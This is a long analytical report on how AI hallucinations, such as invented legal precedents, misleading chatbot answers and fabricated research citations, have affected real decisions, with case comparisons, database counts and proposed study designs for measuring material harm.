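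In another CPS case, nobody caught an invented precedent before a decision was made. On 21 April 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy, now 14, over something he allegedly did when he was 11. The written record of the decision referred three times to *R v J*, a precedent that doesn't exist, and six days later a more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision. The boy's lawyers found the error only after the CPS sent them the record in October, less than two weeks before a High Court hearing. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports these dates from the judgment. It also cites a *Guardian* report that the reference to *R v J* came from an AI response to an internet search.

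*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the High Court called the matter "unsatisfactory" but decided that it did not affect the outcome. The dates give some support for that, because the CPS had decided to charge the boy in October 2025, six months before the prosecutor wrote the record, so it already favoured prosecution. But the boy's lawyers had asked for a review because they hoped the CPS would change its mind, and a precedent that the prosecutor cited three times may have made that less likely. A court can find that an error makes no difference to the case before it without establishing what the prosecutor would have decided in April if the error had not been made.

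### A plane ticket and a jar of salt

The causal claim is stronger when one person asks a question and acts on the answer, because fewer other influences could explain the decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Jake Moffatt needed to travel after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

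The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if the chatbot had made clear that the full fare would apply. Much of the evidence for this was the account of Moffatt, who had a financial reason to say so. But the account is believable because Moffatt asked about the discount before buying and persistently pursued the refund. The airline also had no record of other reasons for the purchase, whereas the police in Birmingham had many other reasons for their decision.

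The chatbot's answer included a link to the page with the correct policy. Clicking it would have exposed the mistake, but browsing records suggest that people seldom click on the sources of an AI summary. The tribunal decided that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another, and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages. It is uncertain whether this was a hallucination by a language model. The conversation was in November 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. An older program that repeated an outdated script would have misled Moffatt in the same way.

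A medical case involved much more serious harm, but the evidence about what ChatGPT answered is weaker. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he bought online. Three months later he went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

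The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. That answer may have contained nothing false, because bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. If the man received a similar answer, he was harmed by applying a true statement to the wrong problem, and the case doesn't involve a hallucination. He had decided to give up chloride before he asked, so ChatGPT could have affected only his choice of the substitute that poisoned him.

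### Comparing the cases

The six cases differ in how the false or misleading statement reached the decision and in what could be undone afterwards.

| Case | Route to the decision | Missing safeguard | Would the decision have differed? | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maccabi fans | Intelligence manager, then commanders, then safety group | Validation by the intelligence unit | Probably not | Until the match |
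| Georgia divorce | Lawyer's filing, then a draft order | The trial judge's check of the citations | Unknown | Yes, on appeal |
| Extradition appeal | CPS filing | A check before filing | Almost certainly not | Nothing to undo |
| Prosecution of a boy | Search result, then the record of a review | A check by either prosecutor | Probably not | Partly, but not the months under prosecution |
| Air Canada | Chatbot to customer | Accurate information from the airline | Probably yes | Yes, with money |
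| Bromide poisoning | Chatbot to user | A health warning or a doctor's advice | Possibly | He recovered after three weeks in hospital |

The clearest material change, the plane ticket, cost a few hundred dollars. The decisions by police and prosecutors had larger consequences, but each involved other evidence, several people and an institution that already favoured the result. These conditions make it harder for one false statement to change a decision, and harder to prove that it did. A commander, for example, may not know which of 20 reported facts determined the decision. The entries in the table therefore partly reflect how much each record shows.

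In the threat model, judges were well protected and police poorly protected, and the cases give some support to both predictions. In each of the three legal cases, the opposing side or the court could search for a text, and eventually someone did. In the police case, Maccabi's supporters had no role in police planning meetings and did not see the intelligence about them. The *Sunday Times* first questioned the force's account more than two weeks after the match, once the written report had leaked.

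But an opponent can help only if they receive the document. The boy's lawyers could do nothing about *R v J* for five months because the CPS had not sent them the record. Reversal on appeal also does not fully undo the harm. The woman in Georgia won a new hearing, but she first had to bring an appeal, and the fine on the lawyer was a penalty that did not compensate her for her time.

### Why cases cannot supply a rate

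A single well-documented case is enough to show that an official can use an invented fact before anyone catches it. The trial judge in Georgia, for example, signed an order that contained two. Cases can also reveal routes that laboratory experiments miss, such as how a Copilot answer gradually became police intelligence. They can't show how often any of this happens, because nobody knows how many similar errors remain undiscovered.

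A list of known cases can't show how many errors occurred unless we know what share of them investigators find. A hundred confirmed cases would imply 200 errors if investigators find half of them, but 5,000 if they find one in 50. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which reached 100 confirmed and suspected British cases in October 2026, has the same limitation. Calculating a rate would also require the number of comparable decisions in which somebody used AI, and police forces can't count uses that their staff conceal.

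The errors that become cases are also unusually easy to prove, because people can check whether a court decision or football match exists. A slightly wrong summary of a real judgment may do as much damage but is harder to spot, so wholly invented facts are probably overrepresented in known cases compared with subtle distortions.

These cases also can't establish whether people make worse decisions with AI than without it. They leave out decisions that AI improved, because nobody opens an inquiry when a prosecutor finds a real precedent with an AI search and drops a weak case. Human errors also get less attention when they appear next to an AI's. In the West Midlands report, Cooke attributed one of the eight listed inaccuracies to AI. The committee later linked some claims about Amsterdam to Copilot as well, but the force itself had exaggerated or misunderstood several things. Without AI,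 the same officers might have left out the match against West Ham but still claimed that there were 5,000 police officers in the Netherlands.

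## Counts of invented citations in courts and research papers

A large collection of cases may show a trend that single cases can't, and invented citations are the easiest hallucinations to count.

### How a decision enters the court database

Journalists and researchers mostly rely on Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris, started it in April 2025. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), he finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material, usually a fake precedent. An opponent's allegation is not normally enough, though he makes some exceptions.

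The database had 129 cases from 12 countries in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. It had 712 by late December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The count reached 1,455 by mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by late November.

About 70% of the cases come from the United States. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 1,116 US cases out of a total of 1,600, along with 173 in Canada, 74 in Australia and 59 in Britain. The US count is high partly because Charlotin can get court documents more easily there than elsewhere.

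The commercial legal databases Lexis and Westlaw attach a notice to decisions that discuss invented citations, so their counts can be used to check the American figures. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared the three counts in early June 2026.

| Source | Federal courts | State courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | About 720 | About 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
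| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal counts are within about 12% of each other, but Charlotin's state count is more than twice Westlaw's. All three counts are probably least complete for state courts, which hear most American cases.

### Who files them and what happens next

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026. Of the 1,492 US entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

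Self-represented litigants account for most of the cases in the database, which fits the threat model's prediction that they file false citations more often than lawyers do. But this is weak support, because the database doesn't show how many documents each group filed. A finding about small law firms has the same problem. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the 129 firms and offices responsible were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small practices also make up most of the American legal profession, so they might account for most of the cases even if their lawyers were no more careless than others.

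Many lawyers receive only a warning. Of the 587 entries involving US lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. These payments include fines and reimbursements of the opponent's legal fees.

Penalties are weak evidence of whether a false citation affected the case. In May 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana found seven fabricated or misrepresented quotations in a request to exclude evidence, which a lawyer had used Claude to write. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 but granted part of the request. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win "because they were right on the merits".

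### Courts that relied on an invention

The entries that matter most for decisions are those in which a court relied on an invented source before anyone noticed. The database has no field for this, so counting them would require reading the decisions. It does record who used AI, which gives a partial answer. Only about 20 of the 1,492 US entries list neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant, and those 20 include experts and prosecutors as well as judges, so entries in which a judge alone used AI are at most about 1% of the US total. That figure excludes entries that list both a lawyer and a judge, and probably also orders like the one in *Shahid v. Esaam*, where the false citations appear to have come from a lawyer.

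heise online's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments* describes rulings by two federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, that contained errors from AI. The parties noticed immediately, and both judges replaced their rulings. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) reports that Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling part of a federal case in California, almost put invented cases from a law firm's brief into an order. Wilner believed the citations at first, but then discovered the problem and ordered the firms responsible to pay $31,100.

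The database misses the worst cases, in which a judge relies on a fake precedent and nobody notices. It only includes fake citations that a court has written about.

### What makes the count rise or fall

The number of new entries depends on how many filings people write with AI, how often those filings contain an invented citation, how often someone notices, and how often a judge then writes about it. If the number of filings written with AI doubled and the share of invented citations that someone notices rose from 40% to 60%, the count would triple with no change in the number of errors per filing.

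AI use has clearly risen. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022. The exact share is uncertain because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. To calibrate their estimate, the researchers compared complaints with filings from before ChatGPT and with filings from Charlotin's database, which they knew involved AI.

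The rate of false citations has not fallen steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or paired one case's name with another's reference. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cite more cases in each document, so a document may contain more false citations even if the rate is lower. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, and these results don't show how often its successors invent cases.

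Opponents also have more reason to look for fake citations, because courts now make the side that filed them pay for the time spent exposing them. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations. Judges, however, may become less willing to write about the problem. A judge who has already written several long opinions on fake citations may give the next case only a sentence, which would not qualify for the database.

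The count seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and that may be right, but the recent figures are incomplete because some cases are found late. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) put the total at 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026. The other 939 were from earlier years, for which the database had only 712 near the end of 2025, so late discoveries raised the earlier total by almost a third. A rise of only 23% would bring the third quarter's count up to the first quarter's present figure. Courts also take time to rule, so a decision in September may concern a brief from the spring.

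The total is small compared with the number of lawsuits. US federal trial courts receive roughly 300,000 new civil cases a year. Even if all of the roughly 720 federal decisions in Charlotin's database had come in one year instead of three, they would amount to about one case in 400. If people used AI in a third of federal cases, as in Santa Clara's complaints, they would amount to about one in 140 of the cases where AI was used. Both figures leave out inventions that nobody caught. Robert reports that Charlotin himself thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

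### References to research that doesn't exist

Researchers can check millions of papers for invented references without waiting for someone to complain, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of the court counts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. They searched for each cited title in two large bibliographic databases, then searched Google Scholar for the titles they hadn't found.

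Some references to real works always fail to match, perhaps because software misread the title or no database lists the work. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the later increase as hallucination. This method estimates how many references are invented but doesn't identify which ones.

| Collection | Papers audited | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
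|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 374,807, a 10% sample | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. Most affected papers had only a few, which suggests that many authors failed to check some of an AI's suggestions, rather than that a few authors invented whole lists. On arXiv, papers with stronger signs of AI writing had more unmatched references, which supports the idea that AI is a major cause.

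A second large study, by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, tried to identify the invented references individually. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), they found 4,046 in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the detection system was 91% accurate, based on checks by independent human reviewers. If this means that 9% of the flagged references were real, about 360 of the 4,046 were false alarms, far too few to explain a tenfold increase.

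The two studies agree on the trend but not on the number of invented citations. Both searched PubMed Central, yet Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 alone is twice the number Topaz and colleagues found over more than three years. Topaz and colleagues probably missed many, because they had to be confident that each reference was invented. Zhao and colleagues may have counted some real works as invented, because their estimate would include the effect of anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022. The true number is probably between the two.

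Smaller studies also found increases. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. Researchers in that field should know better than most what language models get wrong. In the Netherlands, the share of articles with such references has risen sevenfold since ChatGPT's release, according to *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site.

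A failed search does not prove that a reference is invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, searched a second database for 904 references that its first search had failed to match, and matched all but 239. Even then, it called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches by hand found nothing and some of the reference's details were clearly false.

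### Whether any of them changed a finding

There is little evidence that an invented reference has changed a research finding, perhaps because few people have looked. Topaz told 林 that journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the study. Many references only support background statements, and a paper's own data would be the same without them.

*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes retractions that show how hard it is to judge the effect of invented citations. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain because most of its dozen or so references could not be found. The authors had given Microsoft Copilot the identification numbers of papers in a medical database and asked for formatted references, which they didn't check. If those numbers belonged to papers the authors had read, Copilot's errors made real evidence untraceable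 but didn't add false evidence. Another retracted paper, on fertility in Hong Kong, also contained invented references, but that alone doesn't show that its results were wrong.

References matter more when they are the evidence, as in reviews of earlier studies, which doctors' treatment guidelines draw on. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that inventing a citation in such cases can amount to fabricating data. Topaz and colleagues found 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, which probably explains part of the difference.

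Companies known as paper mills sell fabricated studies to researchers who want publications, and some of these studies have already been cited in systematic reviews. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identifies 17 reviews that each cited paper-mill articles at least three times. The US government cited one of these reviews in a 2023 rule that added uterine cancer to the health conditions linked to the World Trade Center attacks. The citation doesn't show that the government would have decided differently without the fraudulent studies. Invented references should be less dangerous than paper-mill articles in one respect, because a reviewer can add a paper-mill article's fake results to an average, while a paper that doesn't exist has no results to add unless the AI invents those too.

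Zhao and colleagues mention that journalists found fake citations in a prominent US government report on children's health, and that officials played them down. Officials may have cited false evidence for a conclusion they had already reached, as with the invented football match in Birmingham.

### Do invented sources spread?

Courts have mostly avoided repeating the best-known invented precedent. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that first drew wide attention to the problem, the judge attached one of ChatGPT's fake opinions to the ruling. Lexis and Westlaw both loaded the fake opinion as if it were ordinary law, with links to other fake cases, but within days they replaced the text with an image and added warnings. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* at least 265 times, but only one had cited the fake opinion, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer for the same kind of mistake.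 An obscure fake in an unlabelled order could be more likely to spread than this one, which was famous and labelled by editors.

Research has weaker protection against invented citations. Of the unmatched references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% remained in the published journal versions. Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. A researcher who checks an invented title there may find an entry and conclude that the work exists. The audit has the same weakness, because it counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so it could miss invented titles that enough papers cite.

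When two papers cite the same invented reference, each may have got it separately from AI rather than one copying it from the other. Different coding models similarly invent the same package names. Academic records can also list invented authors. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) describes a preliminary study that found 1,655 records crediting academic work to people who apparently don't exist.

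AI systems could learn these fake references from the papers and repeat them. Zhao and colleagues consider this likely because developers often train models on the same open collections. According to Kalai and colleagues, models are more reliable about facts that recur in their training text. A fake reference that appears in many papers might therefore be easier for a model to reproduce than a real one that appears once. This is still a prediction, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether any model had learned a particular fake reference.

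### The cost of checking

An invented citation can waste people's time even if it fools nobody. In New York, magistrate judge Lee Dunst found that five cases cited in a routine request didn't exist, and he had to research how courts punish lawyers for misusing AI instead of just deciding the request. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* lists the work that can follow, including orders demanding an explanation, hearings, written sanctions and appeals. It also notes that the federal judiciary has no standard data on the problem, so nobody can calculate the total time lost.

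Fake cases can take longer to check than real ones, because a failed search might mean that the case is invented or that the reader looked in the wrong place. AI has also made real citations harder to check. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous cases. Other courts had cited its median case more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. A self-represented opponent who can't afford Lexis or Westlaw may have trouble finding the less famous cases. Librarians and database editors also have to find the fakes in published rulings and make sure that none of them links to a real case.

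Journals face a similar burden, with far more references. If reviewers spent a minute on each reference in papers with 50 references, they would need about 230 hours to find each paper with an invented reference, at Topaz and colleagues' rate for early 2026. Most of that time would go to papers with nothing wrong, so routine checking by hand makes little sense. Authors can also miss errors even when they check. Topaz verified the references in a commentary edited with a chatbot but still submitted it with an invented reference, which the journal's editor noticed.

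Software can do the easiest part of checking citations, which is finding out whether the cases exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection. The tool cannot tell whether a real case supports the argument, so someone still has to read the case.

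AI checkers attempt that harder task, with mixed results. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs and added some false case summaries written by AI. GPT-5, which could search legal databases, caught 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which suggests about six in ten of its warnings were false. Newer models would probably do better, but real briefs contain fewer errors than the test did, so a larger share of the warnings could be false. A clerk or an opponent would have to look up a correct citation for each false warning.

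## Studies that would show a material effect

An experiment could show how many decisions an AI system's false answers change by comparing people whose system sometimes gives false answers with people whose system never does. Counts of invented citations can't show how many decisions the citations changed. But the experiment would need thousands of participants, even if false answers did a lot of damage.

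Suppose that 5% of a system's answers are false, and that a false answer raises the chance of a wrong decision from 20% to 60%. Someone who receives a false answer is three times as likely to decide wrongly. But 95% of people receive a correct answer, so the overall share of wrong decisions rises only from 20% to 22% (0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 60%), and the experiment has to detect that difference.

A standard formula, which *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* explains, gives the number of people needed in each group. For a yes-or-no outcome it becomes

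*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*w*₁(1 − *w*₁) + *w*₂(1 − *w*₂)] / (*w*₁ − *w*₂)²

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the shares of people in the two groups who decide wrongly. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if there is no real difference, the study will wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size.

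20% against 22%: 7.85 × 0.3316 / 0.0004 ≈ 6,500 people per group

20% against 60%: 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.16 ≈ 20 people per group

A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives about 6,510 and 23. Researchers make the second comparison when they seed errors by giving everyone in one group a false answer.

Statisticians call this problem dilution. *The distillation method* (Adams, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes it in trials where many patients assigned to a treatment never receive it, so a treatment that works can appear useless. In the paper's example, 65% of the patients took part in the treatment. In a trial of ordinary AI use, only the 5% who get a false answer receive the "treatment". If only 1% of the system's answers were false, the trial would need about 158,000 people per group, even though each false answer would do as much damage as before.

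Dilution makes small experiments with seeded errors more practical, because a university laboratory can recruit 40 people far more easily than 13,000. It also makes null results from ordinary use hard to interpret. A trial with 500 people per group has only about a 12% chance of detecting the rise from 20% to 22%. If it found no difference at all, its 95% interval would still run from about −5 to +5 percentage points, so it couldn't rule out even the four-point rise that would occur if every false answer led to a wrong decision. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues had a similar problem, because its interval was wider than the range they had called negligible.

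A trial can also find no effect because the AI's correct answers offset the harm from its false ones. No real system is free of errors, so the comparison group usually consists of people without AI. If both groups decide wrongly 22% of the time, the trial will correctly find that access makes no difference on average, but it can't measure how much harm the false answers did.

Researchers can't make up for lost statistical power afterwards by comparing people who received false answers with those who didn't, because hard questions make both false answers and wrong decisions more likely. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* warns that lost power can rarely be recovered without assumptions nobody can check, and advises planning a larger sample from the start. Researchers could also choose questions that the system often gets wrong, though the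 result would then apply only to similar questions. If 40% of the system's answers were false, wrong decisions would rise from 20% to 36%, and 120 people per group would be enough.

### A large trial with ordinary errors

The most direct way to measure the net effect of access to AI is to give some people an AI system, leave its errors as they are, and track what happens to everyone. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues did this at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients without a doctor present, to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool checked their notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal.

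Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The main flaw of this design is that it needs so many people. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. One of them, Bilal Mateen, says detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026). The researchers warn that finding no difference doesn't prove the tool is as safe as ordinary care.

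Harm from bad advice would have been especially hard to detect. Doctors reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, close to the 5% in the example above, and the officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the 1,000 cases.

Mistakes in care are more common than treatment failures, so a trial can detect a change in them with fewer patients. The doctors who reviewed the notes rated treatment plans as appropriate more often in the AI group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same chain of clinics, found 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. But many of these mistakes never harm a patient, so reducing them may not improve patients' health.

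Even a very large trial can be inconclusive if the outcome varies a lot for other reasons. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 advertising experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. The typical 95% confidence interval for a campaign's return was still more than 100 percentage points wide.

### Seeded errors in realistic work

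Researchers can measure the effect of false answers by planting them deliberately, so that correct answers don't dilute the effect. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) had 120 medical students prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for them. Depending on the case, the software gave a correct alert, gave no alerts, or missed the dangerous medicine and raised an alert about a safe one.

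| Alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine | Withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The software wasn't a language model, but few studies of language models have all three conditions. Comparing them gives a break-even point, which is how often the software could be wrong before students would do better without it. For missed dangers, it is (49.1 − 8.3) / (77.8 − 8.3), or about 59% of cases. For safe medicines withheld, it is (7.4 − 5.3) / (64.3 − 5.3), or about 4%. The second figure is rough, because the difference between 7.4% and 5.3% could be due to chance. Still, the same software could help students catch more dangerous medicines while leading them to withhold more safe ones that patients need.

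This calculation assumes that people trust the software equally however often it errs, which is unlikely. That is the design's main flaw, because seeded errors are usually far more frequent than natural ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid real money to use the tool for a chance at a 50-cent reward. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively.

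An experiment in which half the answers are wrong may underestimate how readily people accept an error from a system that is usually right. Qazi and colleagues' first trial, which had errors in half the cases, may have had this problem. Researchers could instead give each person 19 correct answers and one false one, with the false one late in the session. This would take more of each participant's time but wouldn't require more participants.

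### Deciding again without the error

Researchers could also draw a random sample of completed decisions in which somebody used AI and check every factual statement in the files. They would remove any false statements and have people who had never seen the file make the decision again, to estimate how many real decisions depended on an error. Only the files with errors would need a new decision, so files without errors wouldn't dilute the effect. If 5% of files contained a false statement, about 40 out of 800 would need a new decision.

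*The Bellmon Report*, from the US Social Security Administration, describes a similar exercise from the early 1980s. Judges had approved more than 60% of a sample of disability claims. The agency removed everything related to the claimants' in-person appearances and gave the files to other judges, who approved 46%. When it also removed the evidence added after the earlier state-level decision, approvals fell to 31%.

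This comparison is flawed because people disagree even about identical files. In the agency's main sample of 3,600 cases, judges had approved 64%. Its Appeals Council, applying the same standards to the same evidence, approved 48% and rejected 37% of the claims the judges had approved. Some of the fall from 60% to 46% may therefore have come from using different judges. An audit of AI errors should give some of the new reviewers the original file and others the corrected one, so that the two groups' files differ only in the error.

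Removing a false statement may not remove its influence, and an audit would miss the influence that remains. If someone had deleted the invented football match from the West Midlands police report, the officers who wrote the rest of the report would still have believed that the match took place.

Disagreement between people making a decision matters less when the decision is a calculation. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies, after removing retracted trials. This changed the direction of the result in 8.4% of them and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Researchers could similarly test how meta-analyses change when an AI system extracts figures wrongly from papers. A changed result may not change a doctor's decision, though, since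 the doctor may not have relied on it.

A cheaper study would start with known errors and track what they led to. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. These errors arose in ordinary care and changed treatment, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of those patients would have received the drugs anyway.

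### Rollouts, bans and outages

Sometimes an outside event gives or removes access to AI for reasons unrelated to the people affected. *Beyond Code* (2025) used one country's temporary ban on ChatGPT to study programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Output fell by 15.2% among novices and did not change significantly among more experienced programmers. An employer could create a similar comparison by introducing an AI system in one office at a time, in random order.

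Researchers can use such events to measure the net effect of access in ordinary life. As *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out, they usually lack data on individual tasks, so they can't trace a change in outcomes to a false answer. A better event would change the error rate but not access. For example, if Google had moved its search summaries to a more accurate model a month earlier in some regions than in others, researchers could have compared people's beliefs between the two groups of regions.

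The study must not let people choose when they start using AI. For example, if researchers date a scientist's adoption of AI from the first paper that shows signs of it, that month always contains a paper, so AI appears to have raised the scientist's output. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) shows in a simulation that this kind of bias produces a spike only in the month of adoption, and that comparing longer periods before and after removes the bias. The same comparison applied to years before ChatGPT existed found changes of about −0.9% and 0.0%, close to the expected zero.

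### Asking again after a correction

A false belief that lasts a day usually does less harm than one that lasts a year. To measure how long false beliefs last, researchers could correct a random half of the participants immediately and the rest at the end of the study, and ask everyone the same question a month after the false answer. The main flaw is that participants who hear the question again may realise that something was wrong and look it up, which can change the result.

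No close precedent exists for ordinary AI answers, but retracted research offers a rough parallel. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that after a journal retracted a trial, only 5% of the systematic reviews that had used it were corrected. That doesn't prove the reviewers still believed the trial, since some may never have heard of the retraction and others may have moved on to new work. A study of AI answers should therefore record both whether each person saw the correction and what they believed later.

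### What to measure

A study needs to record what people believe before and after they see the AI's answer, whether they check it, what they choose and what happens as a result. Without knowing what people believed beforehand, researchers can't tell those the AI misled from those who were already wrong. But asking beforehand may make people more careful, so it's best to ask only a random half of participants.

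A browser record can show that someone opened the state election website, but researchers also have to ask that person whether they found the deadline there. None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed varied the subject of the questions to see whether people check some subjects more carefully. An experiment with questions about both voting rules and medicines could test this.

A study also needs the same measurements for people without AI. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) is a useful model. Each of 101 physicians completed two cases with ordinary references, two with an AI chatbot and two with any resource they liked. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians largely cancelled out. The third condition came closest to normal work, where people can ignore the AI or use several systems.

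### Results that would count for and against

Researchers should set their thresholds for a material effect before they collect data, because almost any result can look large or small afterwards. Anthis and colleagues did this for one of their comparisons, choosing five cents as the smallest difference that would matter. The thresholds proposed below are for one belief, about the deadline for returning a ballot, and one decision, about the dose of a drug.

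| | Voting deadline | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Believing, a week later, in a date after the real deadline | Prescribing a dose that could cause serious harm |
| Assumed share of false answers | 10% | 1% |
| Threshold for a false answer, compared with a correct one | 20 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Threshold for access to AI, compared with ordinary sources | 2 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |

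A result would show a material risk if its whole 95% interval lay above the threshold, and would count against one if the whole interval lay below it. An interval that included the threshold would be inconclusive.

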